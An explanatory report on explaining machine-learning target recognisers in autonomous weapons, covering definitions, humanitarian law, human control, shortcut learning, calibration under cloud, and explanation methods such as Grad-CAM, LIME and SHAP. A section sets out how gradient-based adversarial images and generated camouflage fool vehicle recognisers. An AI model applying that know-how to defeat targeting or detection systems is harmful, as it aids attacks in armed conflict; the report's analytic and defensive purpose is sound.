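# Explaining the decisions of machine-learning weapons, and what the limits mean for human control

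## What autonomous weapons do and what it means to explain a decision

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons use machine learning, as does some of the software that proposes targets to human crews. To build a model that tells tanks from tractors, for example, engineers run a training program over many labelled images until the model sorts new images well enough, instead of writing the rules themselves. Even when the model sorts very well, nobody, including its makers, may be able to say why it gave a particular image its label. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box, because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons from its workings. Armed forces, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much this matters when an output can lead to an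 attack, and about which other safeguards could take the place of an explanation.

### Autonomous weapons, piloted weapons and advisory software

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes this as the standard view, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses much the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that the user therefore does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The user does have a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area with a warhead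 on board) carry a profile of radar frequencies and dive on any matching transmitter they detect.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person decides what its missile will hit and when, however far the drone flies from its crew. The pilot watches the video feed, picks out a vehicle and releases the missile.

Unlike autonomous weapons, decision-support systems only propose or rank targets, and a person still authorises the attack. *What are LAWS?*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer-vision aid that highlights notable objects in an operator's field of view but cannot act on them. A higher-stakes example is the target-generation software that Israeli forces have used in Gaza. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), Israel has released little about how the software works but maintains that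 it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement.

In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The ICRC, which reports these figures, calls the count non-exhaustive.

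Many autonomous weapons contain no machine learning. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since about 1980, opens fire if an incoming object's speed and heading fall within set limits. Landmines are simpler still, and UNODA counts them as weapons with autonomous functions, as do Lundgren and Wood. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. It is hard for outsiders to establish how far that is still true. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that militaries are adding autonomous capabilities and that public information often does not show how much a person had to do with a given attack.

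Lundgren and Wood complain that the standard definition is too broad because it covers both mines and missile-armed drones. That breadth is useful for the question of explanation because it shows that autonomy and opacity are separate properties. A mine is fully autonomous, yet anyone can understand its trigger, while an advisory system in which a person makes the final decision may rely on a model that nobody can understand.

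### Where a trained model can enter an attack

For example, a drone that searches a stretch of road for military trucks carries out an attack in five stages, any of which can use a trained model.

- Detect: the system picks an object out of the background. Older sensors do this with a fixed threshold on heat or radar return, while a trained model does it from patterns in past images.
- Identify: the system settles what the object is. Here the usual component is a recogniser, a trained model that turns sensor data into a label such as "military truck" and a score, say 0.91 out of 1.
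- Select: the system settles which of the identified objects to attack. A fixed rule may be enough (the nearest truck that scores above 0.8), or a further model may rank the candidates.
- Engage: the weapon fires, or steers itself into the target. A trained model can keep hold of the target during the approach.
- Assess: a person or a program judges the effect from new images, which may lead to a second attack.

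Writers divide these stages differently. The ICRC counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of "select". The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) discusses Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system. It treats the radar detection of an object as selection, and the judgement that the object is worth shooting at as part of engagement. People and machines can also share a single stage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes an American missile that was to release six anti-armour submunitions over a group of vehicles. A person chose the group, and each submunition then selected its own vehicle.

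So a request to "explain the decision" can mean several things. Someone may want to know why the system detected the object, why it labelled the object a truck, or why it attacked this truck and not the next one. The fixed rule about the nearest truck fully explains the choice between trucks, but it doesn't explain why the object was labelled a truck. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a truck, the system can attack the bus even though every later stage works as its designers intended.

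### Four questions about one attack

Suppose the drone does hit a bus. An inquiry could ask whether anyone could have foreseen that it would attack a bus on that road, how often it makes this sort of mistake, why the recogniser labelled this particular bus a truck, and whether enough of a record survives to reconstruct what happened. People debating military AI often use the word "transparency" for all these questions without distinguishing them, and Marijan shows that different governments use the word to mean quite different things.

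The question about foresight concerns predictability, or how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. The question about frequency concerns reliability, or how consistently a system performs its intended function under stated conditions. A system can have one without the other. A recogniser that labels 98 of every 100 test images correctly is reliable by that measure, but if all its errors involve snow-covered vehicles and nobody has noticed, its users will wrongly expect it to work in snow. Conversely, a fuse that fails every time the temperature drops below minus twenty is unreliable in the cold, but its crew can predict the failure.

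Snow on vehicles is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and the conditions in which soldiers use it. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) warns that people cannot always expect autonomous systems to perform in the field as they did in tests, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

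An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Someone who asks why the recogniser identified a truck is asking for one. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, an earlier UNIDIR study by Holland Michel (2020), starts from the idea that an AI system should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. He calls the first property predictability and the second understandability. A system can have either one without the other.

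A recogniser that picks out warships on open sea in clear weather can be predictable but opaque. After thousands of trials in those conditions, its crew may know very well what it will do, though nobody can say which features of the image drive the label. The radar-hunting munition can be easy to understand but hard to predict. Its whole rule might fit on one page, but if its users launch it over a region where they do not know which radars will be switched on, they cannot say what it will hit. Reading the rule more carefully will not help them, because what they lack is information about the region.

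The ICRC makes a similar distinction but uses "predictability" for both parts of it. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing how a system works, which is close to what Holland Michel calls understandability. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome. The ICRC considers every autonomous weapon somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it, and says machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. From here on, this report uses "predictability" to mean knowing the outcome.

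The inquiry's remaining question, about the record, concerns traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, model version, settings and human choices behind an output. Even a complete record does not explain the output. Investigators might recover the original image of the bus, feed it to the same version of the model, get "military truck" again with the same score, and still not know why. But they would know who had set the threshold at 0.8, which for some purposes is more useful than knowing the reason for the output.

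These properties are related. An engineer who learns that a recogniser responds to the muddy track around a truck, and hardly to the truck itself, can predict that it will make mistakes in a car park. This is a large part of why people want explanations. But explanations do not always help in this way, and requiring a system to have one property does not ensure that it has the others.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

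Engineers can get an explanation from a machine-learning system in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its steps, such as a short chain of yes-or-no tests. Or they can keep an opaque model and apply a separate method after it has produced its output, which yields a post-hoc explanation. The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation, meaning how closely it matches what produced the output, is always in question. For example, an explanation might say that a model identified a military truck by its six wheels and canvas cover. That sounds reasonable, but it is false if the model was responding to the mud. Marijan reports that some scholars regard much of what explanation research offers as an "ersatz understanding" of the black box, because the methods only approximate the model.

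How faithful and detailed an explanation needs to be depends on who will use it. Lundgren and Wood cite work describing explanations as inherently contextual, tied to an audience and a task. Five audiences matter for weapons.

The designer works months or years before any attack, has time and technical training, and wants to find what causes the model's errors in order to remove them. For a designer, an explanation that is plausible but does not reflect how the model reached its decision is worse than none, because it leads the designer to repair the wrong thing.

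The legal reviewer assesses the weapon before an army fields it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This depends on how the weapon behaves across many situations, so the reviewer relies on test results at least as much as on reasons for single outputs. The reviewer also needs a system that does not change. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning during use almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that the law requires.

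A commander decides whether to use the weapon on a given day, in a given place, for a given number of hours. Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of a system connects to the others, and leaves the question open. Before its 2023 revision, the US directive on autonomous weapons had a more practical aim, which was for commanders and operators to understand the system's functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

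The operator sits at the screen during the attack and may have only seconds. The same directive required an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". An explanation for the operator has to be short, so it leaves out detail that a designer would insist on keeping.

An investigator works after the event, has plenty of time, and wants to know about one output on one day. Traceability matters most to this audience, which may also have the least access. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own personnel, from external transparency, towards anyone else, and expects most military AI to stay classified.

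### The law on attacks, and human control

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. These rules apply to every weapon, but it is disputed whether anyone can satisfy them with a system that provides no explanation for its decisions. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with a version of that question.

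Human control is the ability of responsible people to foresee, limit and stop a weapon's effects. Diplomatic texts call it "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Military writers often describe it by the person's role. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" monitors the weapon and can halt it, and a weapon with the human "out of the loop" operates alone. These categories can overlap in practice. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. A commander can switch it off, but it reacts so much faster than any person that the switch may make no difference.

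The ICRC considers supervision real only if the operator has an accurate picture of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. Even then, the operator may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A more faithful explanation might make the operator's picture of the situation more accurate, but it would not provide more time or a means of intervening.

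Much of human control relies on measures that neither require nor provide an explanation of the model's decisions. A commander can confine a weapon to a small area, a short period, a single type of target or a place without civilians, and the ICRC holds that such limits make the consequences more predictable. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the system as it runs and restricts, stops or replaces its action when the system breaches a set condition.

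Governments have so far found it easier to agree that people should understand the effects of autonomous weapons than that they should understand the reasons for the weapons' decisions. In September 2026, a group of governmental experts meeting under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. The group's chair said, in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text leaves out the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

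## How a trained target recogniser decides, and why it holds no readable reason

### From radar image to label

The drone in the earlier example attacked a bus because its recogniser labelled the bus a military truck. Suppose the drone carries a synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes, day or night and in any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides recognition from such images into detection and classification, which correspond to the "detect" and "identify" stages of an attack.

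Once detection has marked a spot, the software cuts out a small square of the image around it. In public research collections, these squares are commonly 128 by 128 pixels. At that size, the recogniser starts with 16,384 numbers, each recording how strongly one small patch of ground reflected the radar.

Most recognisers today are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, and every unit does the same small sum. It multiplies each of its inputs $x$ by a weight $w$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

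$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A unit might cover a patch of three by three pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, and a constant of zero. If the patch is evenly bright, the positive and negative terms cancel and the output is zero. If the pixels on the left have a brightness of 10 and those on the right 200, the output is 3 × (200 − 10), or 570. So this unit responds to an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Units in the next layer combine many such outputs. One of them may respond to a corner, and a unit several layers further on may respond to something like the outline of a vehicle's cab. Researchers call these patterns features.

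The last layer produces one score for each class the model was trained to recognise. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and the system compares the highest fraction with a threshold, such as the 0.8 in the earlier example.

### What the percentage leaves out

The softmax raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

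$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here is the calculation for two objects, a truck in plain view and an object unlike anything in the training images.

| | Military truck | Bus | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in plain view: score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential of the score | 54.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Percentage | 84 | 11 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar object: score | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of the score | 20.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
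| Percentage | 84 | 11 | 4 |

The unfamiliar object matches every class less well, so each of its scores is one point lower. But lowering every score by one divides every exponential by 2.718, which cancels out when the formula divides by the sum, so the percentages stay the same. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 would give the same percentages too. Both objects clear the 0.8 threshold, and because the percentage only compares the classes with each other, an operator who sees "military truck, 84%" cannot tell that the evidence for one of them was weaker.

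Showing the operator the raw scores would only partly solve the problem. Only the differences between scores affect the percentages, so training adjusts those differences, and the overall level of the scores is not a reliable measure of how familiar an object is. The softmax also divides the full 100 per cent among the classes on its list, so the recogniser must label a combine harvester as a truck, a bus or a tractor unless engineers have added an "other" class or a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

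### Why the code and the weights give no reason

Someone who read every line of the drone's program would find instructions to multiply, add and compare. With different weights, the same program could sort photographs of cats. Its ability to recognise trucks comes from the weights, and even a medium-sized network has tens of millions of them.

A training program set those weights, and no engineer chose them. The program starts with random values, or with values left over from an earlier task. It feeds in a labelled image, computes the percentages and measures the error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's share. If the image that got 84, 11 and 4 per cent shows a truck, the error is 0.17. If it shows a tractor, the error is 3.17. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little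 in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The engineers who built the Phalanx gun could explain why they set its speed limits where they did, but the makers of a neural network can explain a weight of 0.0371 only by saying that this value helped to reduce the error on the training images.

As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains, networks encode information across many units, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. This makes it harder for people to read reasons from a network than if each unit stood for one thing, such as wheels or a canvas cover. One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small artificial networks. As an illustration,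 three features can be drawn as arrows from the centre of a graph, 120 degrees apart, with the outputs of two units as the axes. If the features rarely occur together, later layers can tell from the pair of values which one is present, but a person who looks at either unit alone often cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in geometric terms that the axes set by the network's design need not line up with the directions that training finds for features.

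It is unsettled how much of this applies to working recognisers. The researchers who built the toy models called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic units also have other possible causes, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Whatever the cause, the network's internal features are hard to interpret. In radar recognition, some engineers feed physically meaningful measurements into the network along with the image, but *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) points out that the features computed between input and output remain uninterpretable.

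An investigator who reran the model on the image of the bus would therefore get an enormous list of correct calculations, none of which would be a reason that a person could check. People have to run experiments on a model to find out what it has learned.

### Learned shortcuts

A model learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, which may not be what its makers intended. Researchers call an unintended cue a shortcut, and a model that relies on one a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle expressions on the questioner's face and could not answer when he did not see it.

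*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known machine example. It compares two models that both recognised horses very well on a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was an older type of model, based on a statistical summary of each image. The older model relied mostly on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network did not use the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding that software had added to make the images square. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected individual saliency maps (images that highlight the pixels that mattered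 most) and found it only by using software to compare many maps.

Radar researchers have measured something close to the popular but undocumented story of an army network that learned to tell sunny from cloudy weather instead of tanks from empty woodland. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network scored 99.1 per cent on it. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network from scratch. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set covering 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, the network scored 63.3 per cent without the vehicle, compared with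 2.5 per cent for guessing.

These networks were trained only on background, so the figures measure how much information about the target the background contains. An ordinary recogniser may use less of it. With the vehicle alone, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on MSTAR and 87.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR. A 2021 experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, is closer to ordinary use. When they removed the background from images given to an already trained classifier, its accuracy dropped from 98 to 33 per cent. Part of that drop may be because the blanked images were unlike any in the classifier's training data. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but its MSTAR result agrees with findings that go back to 2004.

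Surroundings also affect recognition in thermal images. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) cut people out of thermal drone images and pasted them into other images from the same collection. Moving people from scenes where people stand out poorly to scenes where they stand out well raised the detector's confidence by about 0.15, and moving them the other way lowered it by about 0.11. Both figures allow for the effect of pasting, which Zhang and Su measured by moving people between similar scenes. The samples were small (44 and 36 cases), but the person's pixels stayed the same, so the change in confidence must come from the surroundings.

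### New scenes, angles and gaps in the training images

A shortcut goes unnoticed as long as people use the model in places that resemble those in its training images. Shaya also tested a network trained on vehicles in two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8 per cent on further images from those scenes, but 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When a network was trained and tested on the vehicle alone, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. The network still got more than two thirds of the vehicles wrong, so the shortcut can explain only part of the drop. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied more heavily on the background and scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes.

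The viewing angle also matters. Shaya trained networks on images from some downward angles and tested them on others. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed.

Armies rarely have complete image libraries, so one of Shaya's experiments used a training library with gaps. The network had training images of thirty of the forty vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, but of the other ten only at 15. Shaya tested it at 60 degrees and rotated the types so that each took a turn in the incomplete group. The network recognised only 9 per cent of the images of the incomplete types. It would have recognised 22.4 per cent if no type had had training images at 60 degrees. It assigned 89.5 per cent of the incomplete types'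 images to one of the thirty well-covered types, apparently because it had learned that an image from 60 degrees must show one of them. If the well-covered types were military trucks and the others civilian buses, this would produce the error in the example. Shaya calls such misidentifications confident, though the paper reports no confidence scores.

### Whether 80 per cent means eight in ten

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's labels into bands by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more labels.

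Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration for 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial images. On clean images, the models were right 84 per cent of the time on average, and the typical calibration error was below 4 percentage points. The researchers then added simulated cloud in five grades of increasing severity. At the third grade, average accuracy fell to 34 per cent, and calibration error exceeded 20 points for every model but one. At the fifth, accuracy was 15 per cent, and calibration error ranged from 32 to 82 points. Almost all the models were overconfident. Simulated motion blur did less harm, and accuracy was still 66 per cent at the third grade. The models classified whole scenes and the clouds were artificial, so these figures do not transfer to a weapon that recognises vehicles. They do show that a model can be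 well calibrated on clean images and badly calibrated in poor conditions.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before the softmax. Dividing the scores of 4, 2 and 1 by two gives 63, 23 and 14 per cent, which lowers the model's confidence but keeps the classes in the same order. Engineers choose the divisor using images like those in the training set, and Lehmann and colleagues found that it could not correct for the cloud. A more elaborate method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

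This weakens the obvious safeguard of handing an image to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. Under heavy cloud the models remained confident about many wrong answers, which such a rule would have let through. Thresholds set in one set of conditions can also be unreliable in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies of detectors for road scenes. Both studies set their thresholds on images from the training conditions and kept them when conditions changed, and neither could guarantee how many objects the detector would miss after the change. In one study, recalibration in fog improved the confidence figures, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

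Calibration also depends on what engineers count as a correct answer. A detector draws a box around each object, and engineers usually count the box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Zhang and Su calculate that when a box is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically, this ratio is about 0.87 for an object measuring 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one measuring 4 by 12, the size of the smallest people in drone images. Training with this test treats the box on the small figure as a mistake and lowers the detector's confidence, even though the box is visibly on a person. A system that relied on such a detector to detect people near a target could miss some of them.

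### Images designed to deceive

An enemy will try to fool the model, and can adapt the arithmetic of training to do it. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. An attacker can calculate the same for each pixel, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. If changing one pixel by one grey level narrows the gap between the "truck" and "bus" scores by 0.0002, changing all 16,384 pixels this way narrows it by about 3.3. That is enough to reverse a lead of 2, though a person might see no difference in the image.

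Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In a demonstration that the ICRC described in 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. Recognisers of military vehicles have the same weakness. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), three standard attack methods succeeded 70 to 73 per cent of the time on MSTAR radar images, averaged over eight networks.

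Those attackers knew the model's weights and could edit the image file directly. An enemy on the ground usually has to alter the vehicle itself and may know little about the model. The ICRC also notes that an image that fools one model may not fool another. But *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that computer-generated camouflage, made without using the workings of the models it was tested against, lowered a standard measure of detection precision by at least 47.1 per cent on two image sets. In a small physical test, the detector's confidence clearly dropped when the researchers projected the patterns onto miniature vehicles and photographed them with a phone.

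Engineers can generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. *ARMOR* (2026), which concerns radar recognisers, calls this defence particularly effective but notes that it often requires a larger network, and a small drone has limited computing power. Researchers tend to measure robustness as accuracy against one kind of attack with changes up to a set size, so a good result does not guarantee protection against an enemy who hangs netting over a truck or parks it inside a barn.

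### Models that keep learning in the field

All these measurements are of models whose weights stay fixed after training. Engineers could instead let a weapon keep adjusting its weights during use, which researchers call continual or online learning. In principle this could help with the new scenes on which Shaya's network failed. But the ICRC observed in 2019 that most civilian applications finish training before use, because training during use leads to more errors. Its example was a chatbot that kept learning from its users and soon expressed extremist views.

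Because many features share the same weights, an adjustment that helps the recogniser identify trucks in snow can also change its scores for buses in sunshine. Nobody labels the images in the field, so if the weapon learned from its own outputs, a bus it had mistaken for a truck would become a training example of a truck.

Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could hardly undergo the required testing. After its first update, it no longer uses the weights that engineers tested. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, makes a similar point about certification in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* and adds that an enemy could use camouflage and deception to influence how the weapon adapts. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, and it acknowledges that the apparently autonomous drone attacks reported from Ukraine in 2026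 were not cases of weapons learning from battlefield data. An inquiry into an attack would need a copy of the weights the drone was using at that moment, because two drones that left the factory identical could differ within days. An army can avoid this by freezing the weights during operations and retraining only at base, where it can test each new version, but the drone then meets new conditions with old weights, and the problems of distribution shift return.

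### Which of these surprises research could remove

Some of these surprises persist because nobody can read the model, and better methods might remove them. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are additional networks that try to separate the mixed activity of many units into individual features. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the researchers give a vision model a blank white image, artificially switch on one such feature, and have a language model describe what appears to be there. For radar recognisers, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* proposes breaking the network's internal features down into components that radar engineers already use. If such methods became faithful and complete enough, engineers could discover before deployment that a recogniser relied on the ground around a vehicle.

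They still could not say which landscape the drone would fly over, whether fog would form over the road, or what the enemy had painted on the vehicles' roofs. As with the radar-hunting munition, a readable rule contains no information about the surroundings. Designers might learn from a readable model which paint patterns would cause it to misidentify a vehicle, but an enemy who captured the drone could learn the same thing.

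## Methods for explaining image recognisers and how they fail

Because nobody can read a recogniser's reasons from its weights, researchers have developed post-hoc methods that probe a trained model and show the result as a picture, a list of features or a short formula. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the defence-electronics company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes how a submarine crew might use one. The crew's software examines a fishing boat through the periscope, but neither "military" nor "civilian" scores high enough for it to classify the boat. A heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed to each label, shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, so the crew can discount the harpoon.

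This scenario is hypothetical. The map helps the crew only if the harpoon actually raised the score. A map that highlighted the harpoon for some other reason would look just as convincing.

### Heat maps built from gradients

The simplest heat map, called a saliency map, relies on the same arithmetic that attackers use to design adversarial examples. For each pixel $x_i$, software calculates how fast the truck score $s$ would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient, $\partial s/\partial x_i$, and the map highlights the pixels where it is largest. Researchers use the term "attribution" for the number that a method assigns to a pixel or region.

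A gradient describes only small changes. If the recogniser already has ample evidence for a truck, dimming one wheel slightly may hardly affect the score, so the wheels barely show on the map even if the score would collapse without them. Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by starting from a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of evidence and is often all black. The software fades in the real image in small steps, typically 20 to 300 according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value $x_i$ and its baseline value $x'_i$:

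$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to the difference between the score for the real image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Because of the multiplication, however, a pixel that is black in both the real image and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, even if the recogniser relies on it. This matters for radar images, where a vehicle casts a dark shadow. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) notes that the decisions of radar recognisers depend on the shadow as well as the target. A map with a black baseline would give the shadow almost no attribution.

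Grad-CAM works with features instead of single pixels. In the type of network that scans an image patch by patch, each feature in the last scanning layer has a coarse grid of values, $A^k$, which records where in the image that feature is active. The software averages the gradient of the truck score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the feature a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

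$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The coarse grid limits what the map can show. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and its maps located the signing hand but could not separate the fingers. A truck seen from high altitude might share one or two such cells with the muddy track beside it, so the map could not show which of them affected the recogniser's decision.

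### Explanations from altered copies of an image

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the gradients. The software divides the image into regions, makes many copies with random regions blanked out, and runs the recogniser on each copy. Then it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which regions are present. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task as finding the formula $g$ that minimises

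$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the recogniser's score for an altered copy $x'$, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. The resulting formula might add 0.4 to the truck score for the wheels, 0.3 for the canvas cover and 0.1 for the ground. It is a local surrogate, which means it approximates the recogniser for images close to this one but may be badly wrong for others.

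SHAP assigns the contributions by a rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a cooperative game among its players according to what each player adds. For an image, the features are the players and the recogniser's score is the winnings. If $N$ is the set of all features and $v(T)$ is the score when only the features in the subset $T$ keep their real values, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

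$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|N|-|T|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much the score rises when feature $i$ joins the subset $T$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could join. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so nobody can calculate exact values for 16,384 separate pixels. Instead, the software samples subsets or treats groups of pixels as single features.

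A recogniser can't accept an image with a hole in it, so the software has to replace each feature it removes with something else. Suppose a recogniser gives a vehicle a truck score of 0.9, and an engineer wants to divide the credit for that score between the vehicle's heat signature and its shape. The engineer could fill the gaps with cold, bare ground or with the heat and shape of a typical car.

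| Real features kept | Score with bare ground as background | Score with a typical car as background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| H and S | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With bare ground, heat adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.6 if it comes after shape (0.9 − 0.3), an average of 0.5. Shape adds 0.2 or 0.4, an average of 0.3. With the car, heat adds 0.1 and shape adds 0.4 in either order. So heat ranks above shape with bare ground and below it with the car, although the vehicle, the recogniser and the decision are the same.

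Both calculations are correct. One compares the truck with empty ground, where warmth is unusual, and the other compares it with a car, which is also warm. But an operator who sees only "heat 0.5, shape 0.3" does not know which comparison produced the numbers.

Despite this weakness, Shapley values have been useful to radar engineers. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each MSTAR image into target, shadow and background clutter. Three features have only eight subsets, so they could calculate the values exactly. They filled the removed regions with faint noise, because plain black would have resembled the shadow. The eight recognisers they tested labelled 93 to 98 per cent of the test images correctly, yet clutter accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total attribution. In the most accurate network, clutter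 accounted for 50 per cent and the target for only 27 per cent. Shaya's experiments showed how much information the background contains, and these figures suggest that ordinary recognisers use a good deal of it, though the exact percentages would change with another filler.

Li and colleagues also tested the finding by randomly adjusting the brightness of the clutter so that it no longer differed systematically between vehicle types. The clutter's contribution fell. Engineers have since used the same kind of measurement to compare designs. In *IRASNet* (2024), a network built to ignore clutter had a SHAP value of 0.06 for clutter, compared with 0.20 or more for the alternatives.

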